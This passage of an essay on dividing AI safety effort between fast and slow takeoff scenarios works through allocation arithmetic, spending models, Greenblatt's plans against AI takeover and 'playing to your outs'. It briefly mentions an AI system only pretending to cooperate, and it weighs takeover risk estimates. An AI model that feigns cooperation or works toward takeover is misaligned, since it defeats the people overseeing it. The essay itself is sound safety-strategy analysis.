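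His reply holds up well in the running example. Doubling the effort multiplies the odds by only 1.4, so each researcher-year adds less than the one before, starting with the first. The curve looks S-shaped only because effort is plotted on a logarithmic scale. A curve of this kind has rising returns at the start only if doubling the effort more than doubles the odds. That requires the planner to put more than about 50% of their probability on a single tenfold range of difficulty. Under Cotton-Barratt's own test for problems of unknown difficulty, that share can be no more than 30%.

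A planner might still be unsure which scale is right. If the curve is logistic in effort, dividing the 600 researcher-years 312 to 288 gives a chance of 52.2%, which is 4.7 percentage points lower than putting them all into slow takeoff. If it is logistic in the logarithm of effort, putting them all into slow takeoff is only 1.7 points worse than the split. Between these two plans, a planner should prefer the split only if they give the logarithmic scale more than about a 73% chance of being right.

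However, the linear curve gives an odd result that counts against it. With these figures, a world with no safety work would have a 23% chance of avoiding disaster, and the first hundred researcher-years would add only two percentage points.

Extra effort can also be worth less in fast takeoff on the logarithmic scale if the chance of success there is low enough. Fast takeoff's 2.5 to 1 advantage assumes a 25% chance. If the slow scenario stays at 50%, the advantage disappears when the chance in fast takeoff falls to about 8%. At 5%, the next researcher-year is worth 1.6 times as much in the slow scenario, and at 1% it is worth 7.6 times as much. With the hundredfold gap in background effort that Cotton-Barratt and Ord had in mind, fast takeoff would keep its advantage until the chance fell below 1%. Their argument can therefore hold even for someone quite pessimistic about fast takeoff, but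 not for someone who thinks a sudden jump in ability is practically impossible to survive.

### An S-shaped curve in a spending model

The most detailed use of an S-shaped curve is in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), which considers when a single funder controlling all the money the effective altruism community has set aside for AI risk should spend it. The scenarios are different arrival dates for AGI. Money spent now can help whenever AGI arrives. Saved money grows, but it is mostly useless if AGI arrives before the funder spends it.

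Each year the funder can spend on research or on influence over the people developing AI. Spending adds to a stock of each, and both stocks shrink as research goes out of date and influential contacts lose their importance. The two stocks together determine what Cook and Corlouer call preparedness. The chance that AGI goes well is a logistic function of preparedness in the year it arrives. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises this chance, averaged over all possible arrival dates, with a discount of 2% a year for other catastrophes and anything else that might make the work irrelevant.

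These assumptions give a set of nonlinear differential equations with no known exact solution, so Cook and Corlouer solved them numerically. Optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time, gives conditions that the best schedule must satisfy, and a program searches for a schedule that meets them. Cook and Corlouer warn that the search doesn't always find the best schedule overall. The program also needs around 40 inputs. Cook chose the default values and said he had thought about each for at least five minutes, but sometimes no longer than that.

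Their approximate results for average annual spending between 2022 and 2030, as a share of the funder's money, were as follows.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

They estimated that the community was spending at most 3% a year and concluded that it should spend more in every case. Compared with spending 4% a year indefinitely, the best schedule raises the chance of success, in relative terms, by about 39% if difficulty is medium and the median arrival is 2030, but by less than 2% if the problem is hard and the median is 2050.

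If AGI is probably close, a funder facing a hard problem has to spend very quickly to reach the steep part of the S-shaped curve in time. If AGI is probably decades away, the same funder should save, because a larger sum later can reach the steep part when a smaller sum now could not. If the problem is easy, the funder should spend less quickly in the first case and save less in the second.

Cook and Corlouer also looked for "wagers", cases in which the funder should act against their own forecast. The best schedule rarely involved saving for a late arrival when the funder expected an early one. It could do so if three conditions held together: the chance of success was low but would rise steeply after an amount of preparation achievable within a few decades, the discount rate was low, and influence either did not become much more expensive or was not very important. In their example, the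 median arrival date is 2030, the problem is hard, the discount rate is 0.5% and research can largely replace influence.

The opposite wager is to spend fast even though AGI is probably far away. This is best if the discount rate is very high, or if research is a poor substitute for influence and influence either fades quickly or soon becomes expensive. A funder with a median AGI date of 2050 might then spend heavily at once, while influence over AI developers is still affordable. Cook's default inputs already assumed that influence would eventually cost 50 times as much per unit as in 2015, and that half of any influence gained would fade in under three years. The authors wanted more research on this wager because the opportunity to make it would soon pass.

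Although the chance of success is a logistic function of preparedness on a linear scale, the model's results for money look much more like the logarithmic case. This is because spending has steeply diminishing returns, so spending ten times as much on research in a given year only doubles how fast the stock of research grows. The discounted chance of success was 9% with a tenth of the funder's $4 billion starting sum, 32% with all of it and 67% with ten times as much. Each tenfold increase multiplies the odds by roughly 4.5. But the first $400 million adds about 6 points, the next $3.6 billion add about 2.5 points per $400 million, and the $36 billion after that add only about 0.4 points per $400 million. An S-shaped curve in a model therefore does not guarantee rising returns to the resource the planner is dividing.

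More than half of the wealth behind the $4 billion estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed less than three weeks after Cook and Corlouer published. In their calculations, halving the money lowers the discounted chance from 32% to 22%.

The model barely accounts for other people's work, which strongly affected the split in the running example. Cook and Corlouer think this is probably its biggest weakness, especially for anyone who expects AGI to arrive late. They defend the model by arguing that a small amount of outside research can be ignored and a large amount would make the funder's own schedule irrelevant. But the interesting cases lie between these extremes. A thousand researcher-years from others in a slow takeoff would leave a planner plenty to do and still change where the next researcher-year should go.

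The model represents takeoff speed only through an optional "fire alarm", a period in which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive and can spend a share of the remaining money. In relative terms, a six-month alarm during which the funder spends 10% of the money raises the chance of success by 36%, and a one-year alarm with 20% raises it by 56%. Cook and Corlouer suggest that someone who expects a slow takeoff, with capable AI tools available to researchers, could represent it by raising the returns to spending during the alarm. A version that compared fast and slow takeoffs could naturally start from the alarm, since a fast takeoff might come without one.

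### Playing to your outs

If effort achieves almost nothing in a hopeless scenario, perhaps people should work only on scenarios where success is possible. This is called "playing to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly can't win by playing sensibly and hoping to limit the damage. They have to work out which cards left in the deck, the "outs", would make a win possible, and then play as though they will draw one.

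Ladish applied the idea to AI risk in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, after Eli Rose brought up the card game in conversation. The post was a reply to Yudkowsky, who had written on 1 April 2022 that humanity was very likely doomed and should try to "die with dignity". He meant that people should keep improving the odds of survival, however bad they were. Ladish thought the strategy was right but the slogan was demoralising.

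The allocation formula supports planning for scenarios where work can help, even if they are unlikely. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nobody can make advanced AI safe in the time available, and a 10% chance that 100 more researcher-years would raise the chance of success from 30% to 40%. The work can add nothing in the first case but would add one percentage point overall through the second, so the planner should spend all 100 researcher-years on the second. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's advice to plan as if takeoff will be fast has the same form, although they based it on neglectedness rather than on the hopelessness of other scenarios.

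A Magic player knows what is in the deck, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive advanced AI. Ladish acknowledges this, and says that playing to one's outs might mean spending most of one's time looking for them, for example by searching for alignment strategies or exceptionally talented researchers. A planner who considers only the two or three routes they have thought of will undervalue general work, such as training people, that would help with a route nobody has found yet.

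Another danger is that people will keep assuming whatever makes their plan look good. Ladish calls these assumptions "comfortable improbabilities" and warns against relying on them. Someone might assume that takeoff will be slow, that governments will cooperate and that a particular technique will work. If each is 20% likely and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.8%. To match an alternative that works everywhere, the plan has to be 125 times as effective in that case. Ladish thinks any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, so it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others look unlikely. Estimates of that work's value still have to account for the chance that the others succeed.

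Some plans would also do harm if their assumptions were wrong. Suppose a plan raises the chance of success by 10 points in a scenario with a probability of 10%, and lowers it by 2 points in all others. The expected gain is 1 point and the expected loss is 1.8, so the plan does net harm. If the other scenarios were truly hopeless, the plan could not make them worse, and only the gain would count. A planner who is wrongly certain of doom can therefore justify reckless plans. Ladish says that most crazy or violent plans are unlikely to work anyway, and that his advice does not justify carrying out bad ones.

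Yudkowsky and Ladish both measure progress in the logarithm of the odds. In a single scenario, this ranks plans in the same order as the chance of success does, because the two rise together, but across several scenarios the order can differ. On the logarithmic scale of effort, a planner who maximised the average log odds in the running example would always prefer fast takeoff for the next researcher-year, by 3.3 to 1, even if the chance of surviving a fast takeoff were only one in a million. A planner who cares about whether disaster happens should maximise the overall probability of success instead.

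Log odds are more useful for judging a small contribution to a long joint effort. Starting from odds of 1,000,000 to 1 against, nine fivefold improvements would give odds of about 2 to 1 in favour. The first eight raise the chance from practically zero to 28%, and the ninth raises it to 66%. None of the early improvements looks worthwhile by itself, but the ninth raises the chance so much only because people made the other eight. Someone who makes the first has to believe that others will probably follow.

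Delaney calls the argument that pessimists should favour late arrival dates "playing to your outs". If success is logistic in effort with the same spread at every date, that argument and the opposite one for optimists both follow from the rule of working where success and failure are about equally likely. An optimist might expect a 40% chance of success if AI comes early and 95% if it comes late. If both scenarios are equally likely, an extra researcher-year is then worth five times as much in the early one. For a pessimist who expects 1% and 40%, it is worth 24 times as much in the late one.

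The rule depends on how many worlds the extra work would save. It is easy to confuse these with the worlds that survive, which can be a very different group. Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely, with a 5% chance of success if arrival is early and 95% if it is late. Then 95% of the surviving worlds have late arrival, but an extra researcher-year has the same value in both cases, because the late world would probably have survived without it. If early arrival also has less background effort, the extra researcher-year is worth more there, because the model measures effort on a logarithmic scale.

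### Scenarios defined by political will

Planners can also classify scenarios by political will instead of takeoff speed. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sets out five such scenarios, from strong international cooperation to almost no effort. Each gives safety researchers a different amount of time and support.

| Plan | Who acts | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
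| A | Many governments, through strong international cooperation | Invest heavily in safety for about 10 years during a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government | Secure a lead of 1 to 3 years and spend it on safety |
| C | A leading AI company | Use its lead of 2 to 9 months on misalignment, then quickly hand work over to AI systems |
| D | A small team inside a company with little support from it | Use limited computing power to get research out of AI systems and prepare a plausibly safe handover |
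| E | Almost nobody | Try to increase political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under plan A and 75% under plan E. After weighing how likely each case is against its risk, he concludes that people should mainly try to make plans C and D go better. The staff and leaders of AI companies would carry out both plans, so they have an important role.

A logistic curve helps explain why the best cases to work on might be in the lower middle of the list. The chance of avoiding takeover is 93% under plan A and 25% under plan E. If success is logistic in effort, with the same spread under each plan, the next unit of effort achieves almost three times as much under E as under A. It achieves the most where the risk is about 50%, which is between the two plans. But under plan E hardly anyone would put a technical safety measure into practice, so the first few units of technical work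 may achieve very little. In that case, Greenblatt proposes creating more political will.

The time available is another reason to favour plan C over plans A and B. One more month for safety work would add 11% to 50% to plan C's lead of two to nine months, 3% to 8% to plan B's lead of one to three years, and less than 1% to plan A's lead of ten years. If success depends on the logarithm of the time available, an extra month helps most when the lead is shortest. The comparison is rough, since a month under plan A would involve far more researchers than a month under plan C.

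The plans don't correspond neatly to fast and slow takeoffs. Plan A includes a slow takeoff because governments deliberately hold AI development back. Under plan C, a company's six-month lead could cover all of a three-week takeoff, but only the first tenth of a five-year one. To use Greenblatt's risk estimates to split effort by takeoff speed, a planner would need to estimate how likely each level of political will is in each kind of takeoff. The risk under each plan would probably have to vary with speed as well.

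## When should effort be spread, and by whom?

With logarithmic returns, how widely a planner in the running example should spread effort depends on the budget. Background effort alone gives a 43.8% chance of success. The table shows the percentage points added to that chance by four ways of dividing 600 or 60 researcher-years.

| Division | Gain from 600 researcher-years | Gain from 60 researcher-years |
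|---|---|---|
| Best | 5.91 (325 fast, 275 slow) | 1.28 (all fast) |
| Even | 5.90 | 0.95 |
| All fast | 5.28 | 1.28 |
| All slow | 3.83 | 0.47 |

Diminishing returns are the main reason to spread effort, and they barely affect the small planner. Even the last of its 60 researcher-years is worth about twice as much spent on fast takeoff as on slow takeoff. The large planner's budget is well above 233 researcher-years, the point at which another researcher-year is worth the same in either scenario, so it has reason to spread its effort.

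The large planner does not need a precise split, since any division that gives fast takeoff between about 235 and 425 researcher-years comes within a tenth of a percentage point of the best one. But dividing the 600 researcher-years in proportion to the scenarios' probabilities, 150 to 450, gains only 5.51 points, less than an even split, because it does not account for how much work others will do.

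Foundations face the same question when they choose among causes. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy, which he co-founded, funded work as different as farm animal welfare and AI risk. He guessed that each such cause could use tens of millions of dollars a year well, and that ten times that amount would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder has enough to give ten causes that amount each, and one cause is five times as good as each of the others. Giving everything to the best cause achieves 2 × 5 = 10 units of good, while equal shares achieve 5 + 9 = 14. On these figures, concentrating is better only if the best cause is more than nine times as good as each of the others.

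Karnofsky did not think that people should spread their giving this way if they give $100 a year, or even $100,000, or if they are highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

His guess corresponds to a power law with an η of about 0.7, which in the running example would give 192 researcher-years to fast takeoff and 408 to slow. He was estimating returns for whole causes in 2016, so his guess is weak evidence about safety research today, but few funders have given any number for how fast their returns diminish.

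### Many actors with the same goal

Suppose the 600 researcher-years belong to ten organisations with 60 each. All ten have the same forecasts, and each correctly calculates that its own 60 would do the most good in fast takeoff. If they all act on this at the same time, the field gains 5.28 points instead of 5.91, because each has left the other nine out of its calculation. If they then all hear that fast takeoff is crowded and switch together, the gain falls to 3.83.

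The ten organisations do much better if they choose one after another and can see what the earlier ones chose. If each still works on only one scenario, the first four choose fast takeoff, the next two slow takeoff, the seventh fast takeoff and the last three slow takeoff. The field's effort is then spread almost perfectly, with five organisations on each scenario and a gain of 5.90 points.

In a talk to effective altruists, Cotton-Barratt (2017) considered four scenarios for when transformative AI arrives: within 10 years, in 10 to 25 years, in 25 to 60 years, and later. He warned against everyone choosing the scenario where probability times leverage is highest, because leverage falls as people take up the best opportunities. This approach would work in theory if everyone did the analysis properly and revised it as others acted. He proposed that the community discuss the probabilities,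 leverage and diminishing returns together and agree on an ideal portfolio. Each person could then ask where the community falls short of it and which gap they are best suited to fill.

That requires knowing what everyone is already doing. Delaney wrote that it would still be interesting to analyze how much of the safety community's effort goes towards each range of timelines.

Cook and Corlouer's spending model treats all the money as one funder's, so it doesn't have to account for how funders respond to each other. The economist Philip Trammell told them this was largely the right approach for someone who can allocate the entire AI safety budget and whose choices don't affect what others, such as AI developers, do. Someone who controls only part of the budget has to consider how other funders will respond. This makes the problem a game, in which each player's best choice depends on what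 the others choose, and games quickly become too hard to solve as modellers add detail. Trammell wasn't sure whether the simplification was accurate enough for AI safety.

He also thought the model had mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable. For instance, the relative value of money spent before and after the "fire alarm" seemed to depend on the unit of currency. Cook replied that the main results assumed no spending after the alarm, and that he didn't think the units they had used caused the problem.

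Cook accepted part of the criticism of the single-funder assumption. He had started the project with a narrower field in mind, preventing vast suffering caused by AI, which has roughly one large funder, and he agreed that the assumption fits existential risk less well. He still thought it good enough, because people in the AI risk community share a goal and their work probably has little effect on what AI companies do. Another spending model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, also assumes that all donors to AI safety research decide together.

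If the ten organisations share a goal and a forecast, none of them wants to leave the best division of effort once they have reached it. Each only needs to know what the others are doing. Funders who disagree about the probabilities are in a harder position.

Suppose two funders have 300 researcher-years each. The first thinks fast takeoff is 25% likely, and the second thinks it is 10% likely. If each were the only funder, the first would put 250 researcher-years into fast takeoff and 50 into slow, and the second would put 40 into fast and 260 into slow. Once each accounts for the other's allocation, the first puts all 300 into fast takeoff and the second puts all 300 into slow, because the other funder already covers the scenario each cares less about. An outsider looking at either funder's grants might mistake this reaction to the other funder for certainty about takeoff speed.

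Trammell (2021) showed in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* that funders who differ in patience become polarised in a similar way. In the simplest versions of his model, the less patient funders do all the early spending and the more patient ones do all the later spending. The less patient also have a first-mover advantage, presumably because they can spend their money early and leave the later years to the others.

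### Work that helps in both scenarios

These calculations assume that work aimed at one scenario does nothing in the other. Greenblatt expects work aimed at early AI arrival to stay fairly useful if AI comes late, but he thinks work aimed at late arrival tends in practice to transfer less well if AI comes early. He gives no percentages, and his claim is about when AI arrives rather than how takeoff goes.

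Takeoff speed could produce the same asymmetry. The debate method Shlegeris discussed would work in a slow or fast takeoff, but a bill drafted for a long legislative process would be almost useless in a fast one.

The running example shows how much transfer it takes to change where the next researcher-year should go. Leaving out a constant that affects both scenarios equally, the first researcher-year is worth 0.25 / 100 = 0.0025 in fast takeoff and 0.75 / 1,000 = 0.00075 in slow takeoff. If a share t of the work aimed at slow takeoff also helps in a fast one, and nothing transfers back, then slow-aimed work is the better choice only if

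0.00075 + 0.0025 × t > 0.0025,

which means that t has to be above 70%. If half of the work aimed at fast takeoff also helps in a slow one, t has to be above 85%.

A planner could also choose general work, such as training researchers, that helps in both scenarios. If it is a fraction g as effective in each scenario as work designed for that scenario, it is worth g × (0.0025 + 0.00075). That is more than fast-only work with no transfer if g is at least 77%. This threshold falls as more people enter the field. Once marginal values are equal in the two scenarios, general work only has to be more than half as effective as specialised work, because it adds value in both.

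In his talk, Cotton-Barratt gave a reason to doubt that general work will often be so effective. He thought it was a bad strategy to look for things that are "generically good" on every timeline, because people notice some of the best opportunities only when they picture a particular situation. For example, someone who imagines AI arriving within a few years might ask people already in influential positions what help they need. He thought people should plan most projects with one main scenario in mind and check that the projects would do no harm in the others.

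Transfer also changes the best division of the whole budget. The next table applies two invented patterns of transfer to the same four divisions of 600 researcher-years. In the last column, 80% of the work aimed at a fast takeoff also helps in a slow one, and 40% of the work aimed at a slow takeoff also helps in a fast one. This is roughly the asymmetry that Greenblatt describes for dates.

| Division | No transfer | Half transfers each way | 80% fast to slow, 40% slow to fast |
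|---|---|---|---|
| Best (fast / slow) | 5.91 (325 / 275) | 7.67 (200 / 400) | 8.47 (600 / 0) |
| Even | 5.90 | 7.65 | 7.99 |
| All fast | 5.28 | 7.42 | 8.47 |
| All slow | 3.83 | 7.59 | 7.15 |

If half of the work transfers each way, how the planner divides effort hardly matters. The best of the four divisions beats the worst by a quarter of a percentage point, compared with about two points when nothing transfers. If transfer is much better in one direction, the planner should put everything into the scenario whose work carries over. Transfer therefore reduces the loss from concentrating effort and gives no reason to spread it. In the last column, it makes concentration the best plan even for a large budget.

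So a planner who accepts Greenblatt's asymmetry, and thinks it holds for takeoff speed, has a strong case for aiming almost everything at fast takeoff. But the evidence for the asymmetry is thin. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a related claim in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted under the direction of researchers. They write that planning for the more challenging scenarios often produces tools that also work in less demanding ones. But a slow takeoff may bring problems of its own, such as years of competition between states and arguments over regulation, and a plan for surviving a six-week takeoff would help little with either.

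Forethought's note supports part of Greenblatt's view. Taylor and MacAskill say that direct work on early arrival builds a community of researchers who can move to other problems if AI comes later. But some work for later dates has to start now. Building a strong AI safety community in China, for example, would probably take a long time, and it matters most if AI comes late enough for Chinese developers to lead. They also say that investing in today's leading AI companies transfers badly from early to late scenarios. The investment is worth less on longer timelines because those companies are more likely to have lost value in a slump or fallen behind competitors.

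Work aimed at one scenario can also do damage in another. Cotton-Barratt gave the example of telling everyone that AI will definitely arrive in five years. If it took 25, many people would refuse to listen when the warning came again. Greenblatt expects little harm of this kind from work on early arrival, but a reader argued that AI companies such as Anthropic use the possibility of early arrival to justify building the most advanced systems themselves, and that this speeds up the whole field.

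In the running example, the first researcher-year spent on fast takeoff does more harm than good if it undoes more than 3.3 researcher-years of work on slow takeoff. Ordinary technical research is unlikely to do that, but a campaign that discredits its own warnings might.

### Specialising and switching

People differ in what they can do, so knowing the best division of effort for a field doesn't help an individual much in deciding how to spend their own time. Delaney thinks people should specialise in different timelines even if they have identical forecasts. In his view, staff at leading AI developers and in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones. His rough target, the 30th percentile of the timeline distribution, is best read as a point for the whole community to centre its effort on. He calls it very simplistic and says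 that in theory people should weigh the effects of their actions across all timelines.

Specialising can matter more than choosing the right split. Suppose the 600 researcher-years are divided equally between engineers at AI companies, who are fully effective on fast takeoff and half as effective on slow takeoff, and policy experts, for whom the reverse is true. The overall chance of success rises by 5.90 percentage points if each group works only on its own speciality, by 4.85 if everyone divides their time equally between the two scenarios, and by 3.63 if each group works only on the other's speciality. Individual hedging therefore raises the chance of success by over a percentage point less than specialisation does, although the hours spent on each scenario are the same.

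The person who is best at a task is not always the one who should do it. Cotton-Barratt illustrated this with three Harry Potter characters who have to divide three tasks. Hermione is the best at all of them but can do only one, so the group has to find the arrangement in which everyone does something reasonably well. Similarly, an excellent policy expert might be a better engineer than most engineers and still do more good in policy if few other people can do that job.

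A reader of Delaney's essay suggested listing specific projects, such as international agreements or building the community, and rating each one's leverage at different dates as high, medium or low. A table of these ratings would show which projects are useful in every scenario and which high-leverage projects have few people working on them. A table for takeoff speed would need only two columns, fast and slow.

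The possibility of changing direction later is another reason to favour the more urgent scenario. Delaney points out that people who prepared for early arrival will have time to make new plans if AI turns out to be further off, while people who prepared for late arrival may have no time to do so if it arrives early. The asymmetry is probably stronger for takeoff speed, because we may not know how long a takeoff will last until it begins, and a fast one could be over before anyone has retrained.

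This can change the split considerably. Suppose the hundred people in the running example work for six years before takeoff. If takeoff is fast, they can do almost nothing more. If it is slow, they all work on slow-takeoff problems for another five years, which adds 500 researcher-years whatever they did before. The best division of the first 600 researcher-years is then 450 for fast takeoff and 150 for slow takeoff, instead of 325 and 275. If everyone spent the first of those five years retraining, it would be 425 and 175.

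The argument is weaker for work that cannot be hurried. Delaney's example is community building, which needs years of steady effort. An international agreement might need several rounds of negotiation, each of which must finish before the next can start. Some of the 150 researcher-years left for slow takeoff should go to this kind of work, because the later 500 are a poor substitute.

People also have to notice when it is time to switch, and be willing to. Someone who has spent six years preparing for a fast takeoff may not want to admit that a slow one has started. Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to decide in advance what evidence would make them reassess their plans, such as AI systems that can complete multi-week software projects on their own, or the automation of more than half of AI research. These signs that AI is close would help people choose between dates. A planner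 choosing between takeoff speeds would also need signs of how fast progress was once it had started to accelerate.

### Caution and disagreement about values

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) argued that research teams should work under different assumptions about future AI, such as how closely it will resemble today's systems, so that at least some of them are likely to be right. On this view, a line of research is worthwhile if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions. She gave the example of MIRI's work, which was controversial but rested on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

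Covering more assumptions raises expected value if and only if returns diminish, meaning that a second team on the same assumption adds less than the first. Suppose there are ten teams and ten equally likely assumptions, only one of which is true. Each team adds one percentage point to the chance of success if its assumption is true, however many other teams share it. With one team on each assumption, the teams are certain to add one point. With all ten on the same assumption, they have a 10% chance of adding ten points and a 90% chance of adding nothing, which also averages one point, so a planner using an expected-value model would be indifferent between the two plans.

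A risk-neutral planner gains nothing from the lower variance because the overall chance of success is already an average across the scenarios. In these models, humanity faces takeoff once and either avoids disaster or doesn't, so even someone terrified of disaster should choose the plan with the highest overall chance of avoiding it, provided success is worth the same in every scenario. The ten concentrated teams' own impact is less certain, but humanity's chance of survival is the same.

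Investors have good reason to dislike variance, because losing everything is much worse for them than missing out on a gain. Karnofsky argued that a philanthropist has no equivalent of bankruptcy. A funder who does no good has wasted the money but suffers no further penalty.

Cautious planners can reach opposite conclusions, depending on what they are cautious about. In the running example without transfer, a funder who wants to make the same difference whichever takeoff occurs should put 55 researcher-years into fast takeoff and 545 into slow, which adds 4.7 percentage points in either case. The division with the highest expected value adds 15.7 points if takeoff is fast and 2.6 if it is slow, for an expected gain of 5.9. The funder therefore gives up about a fifth of the expected gain to make the same difference in both cases.

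A planner who wants to maximize the chance of success in the worse scenario should put all 600 researcher-years into fast takeoff. That raises the chance of success there from 25% to 46%, which is still below the 50% that background effort alone gives in a slow takeoff.

Sarma and colleagues treat decision-makers' risk tolerance as separate from their forecasts, so two people with the same forecast may reasonably choose differently. They advise planners to spend less time debating exact probabilities and to prepare for scenarios that are plausible, serious and underprepared for. Fast takeoff would meet these criteria. But a planner following this advice would still need probabilities to decide how much effort each scenario should get.

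Karnofsky's other reasons for diversifying don't depend on caution. One is option value, since a foundation that keeps staff in several fields can expand quickly in any of them if its views change. The same reasoning applies to AI safety. If nearly everyone in the field worked on fast takeoff and a slow takeoff then brought in thousands of newcomers, hardly anyone would be able to train them. Another reason is that a funder with several unlikely bets can learn from how often they succeed. That helps a foundation with many causes, but takeoff will happen only once, and its outcome will probably come too late to teach anyone how to plan for it.

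Karnofsky also argued for diversification on ethical grounds. If people with different values had to agree on how to use resources before knowing who would have them, they might agree that anyone who ended up with far more than the others should spend some of it on each person's most important cause. At the rate of diminishing returns he assumed, the rich person would lose at most about half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, and the others would gain far more by theirs.

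Coefficient Giving's current page on worldview diversification gives disagreement about values as the most compelling reason for the policy. Some worldviews value animals, people alive today and the distant future so differently that the page says they can't be compared on a common scale. The foundation therefore divides its money according to how credible it finds each view, and accepts that it will not maximise impact by any single standard. Some years earlier, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it wrote that judging all its grants on one scale would probably put effectively all its resources behind a single worldview, so diminishing returns alone were evidently not enough to justify the spread it wanted.

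The ethical argument does not apply to the running example's choice between fast and slow takeoff. People who disagree about takeoff speed disagree about a fact, and they can measure success in both cases by the chance of avoiding disaster. The argument is stronger when a planner must choose between preventing an AI takeover and improving the future that follows. Taylor and MacAskill, for instance, disagree widely about how good that future would be. A funder who thinks no common scale can settle such a disagreement might reasonably pay for both kinds of work and use an expected-value model to divide each share between the two takeoff scenarios.

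## What if the work changes which takeoff happens?

Every calculation so far has assumed that the planner's work doesn't change the probability of a fast takeoff. But some people are trying to change that probability. Someone who helps a government limit how quickly companies may develop stronger AI, for example, is mainly trying to make a slow takeoff more likely, and does little to improve the outcome of a fast one.

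Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised only technical researchers to plan for a fast takeoff. They thought it would be a mistake for anyone choosing a strategic direction to do the same, because strategic choices may affect how likely a fast takeoff is. A strategist who treats a fast takeoff as certain will see no value in trying to prevent one.

They urged strategists to push towards a slow takeoff instead, mainly because it would bring far more safety work. They also expected a slow takeoff to bring many competing AI systems, because developers would have time to license their systems and rivals would have time to catch up. They were not sure this would be good overall, but it would probably keep the balance of power closer to today's, and humanity's fate would depend less on whether one particular system was only pretending to cooperate.

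### The missing term

Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 40% in a fast takeoff and 80% in a slow one. Moving one percentage point of probability from fast to slow raises the overall chance by 0.01 × (80 − 40), or 0.4 points. Research aimed at a fast takeoff helps only if one happens. To match that 0.4-point gain, it has to raise the chance of a good outcome in a fast takeoff by 1.6 points if a fast takeoff is 25% likely, or by 4 points if it is 10% likely.

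Work that changes the odds can be called steering. In the notation of the allocation formula,

value of one researcher-year of steering = q × (v_slow × S_slow − v_fast × S_fast),

where q is the amount by which the researcher-year raises the probability of a slow takeoff. The value of research depends on the slope of the success function, but the value of steering depends on its level in each scenario. Background effort therefore affects the two in opposite ways. If thousands of people will work on safety in a slow takeoff, one more researcher adds little there, but a slow takeoff becomes a better place to end up. This is how Cotton-Barratt and Ord could recommend preparing for one scenario and pushing for the other.

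In the running example with logarithmic returns, background effort alone gives a 25% chance of success in a fast takeoff and 50% in a slow one. Shifting one percentage point of probability from fast to slow takeoff therefore raises the overall chance of success by 0.25 points. The first researcher-year of research on fast takeoff raises it by 0.027 points. Steering is a better use of that researcher-year if it shifts more than about 0.11 points of probability, or one point for every nine researcher-years.

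Research and steering are partial substitutes. The best split of 600 researcher-years raises the chance of success to about 41% in a fast takeoff and 53% in a slow one. This shrinks the gap from 25 points to 12, so moving a point of probability from fast to slow is worth only half as much as before. But the value of another researcher-year of research has fallen by more than half, to 0.0064 points, so steering is now the better choice if it moves at least one point for every 19 researcher-years. A planner can treat steering as a third use of the budget and divide the budget so that another researcher-year adds the same value in all three.

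Without any research, ruling out a fast takeoff entirely would raise the overall chance of success from 43.8% to 50%. This gain of about 6.2 points is only slightly more than the 5.9 points that the 600 researcher-years would add. In this example, even completely successful steering cannot do much better than research, because a fast takeoff is only 25% likely to begin with.

Steering is worth more if success is also worth more in a slow takeoff. If the chance of success is 40% in a fast takeoff and 80% in a slow one, and success in a slow takeoff is worth 1.29 to 1.54 times as much (ratios borrowed from Taylor and MacAskill's comparison of arrival dates), then moving one percentage point of probability from fast to slow is worth as much as adding 0.63 to 0.83 points to the overall probability of a successful fast takeoff. If a fast takeoff is 25% likely, research on it would have to raise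 the chance of success there by 2.5 to 3.3 points to match that.

### Estimating the influence

The hard quantity to estimate is q. Part of the 25% reflects facts that nobody can change, such as whether software progress can keep accelerating without new hardware. A campaign can only persuade or compel companies to go more slowly than the technology allows.

Takeoff will also happen only once, so there is no record of how often such campaigns work, and a planner has to multiply guesses. Suppose ten people spend three years on a bill, with a 5% chance that their work causes it to pass. If it passes, it has a 50% chance of binding companies in practice, and a binding law would raise the probability of a slow takeoff by 40 percentage points. The expected shift is 0.05 × 0.5 × 40, or one point for 30 researcher-years, which is worse than research in either comparison above. If the chance that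 their work causes the bill to pass is 15%, the expected shift is one point for every ten researcher-years. That is nearly as good as the first researcher-year of research on fast takeoff and clearly better than the last of the 600.

Safety work can also make a fast takeoff more likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. People worried about AI safety have argued against building it because it would probably be harder to understand and control than a system with a clear internal design. But a system that is hard to understand may also be worse at improving itself quickly, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that people should perhaps prefer the neuromorphic approach. Suppose the chance of success is 40% in a fast takeoff and 80% in a slow one, and the neuromorphic approach lowers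 both by 5 points. It would still be the better approach if it moved more than 12.5 points of probability from fast to slow.

Research on fast takeoff can have the opposite side effect. Cotton-Barratt and Ord worried that drawing attention to the power of self-improving AI might encourage people to build it. In the running example, a researcher-year that made a fast takeoff 0.11 points more likely would cancel its own benefit.

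Steering is worth much less when its direction is uncertain. If a project has a 60% chance of moving one percentage point of probability from fast to slow takeoff and a 40% chance of moving one point the other way, its expected effect is a shift of 0.2 points towards slow takeoff. If the chance of success is 40% in a fast takeoff and 80% in a slow one, that shift raises the overall chance of success by 0.08 percentage points, compared with 0.4 if the project were certain to move the full point towards slow takeoff.

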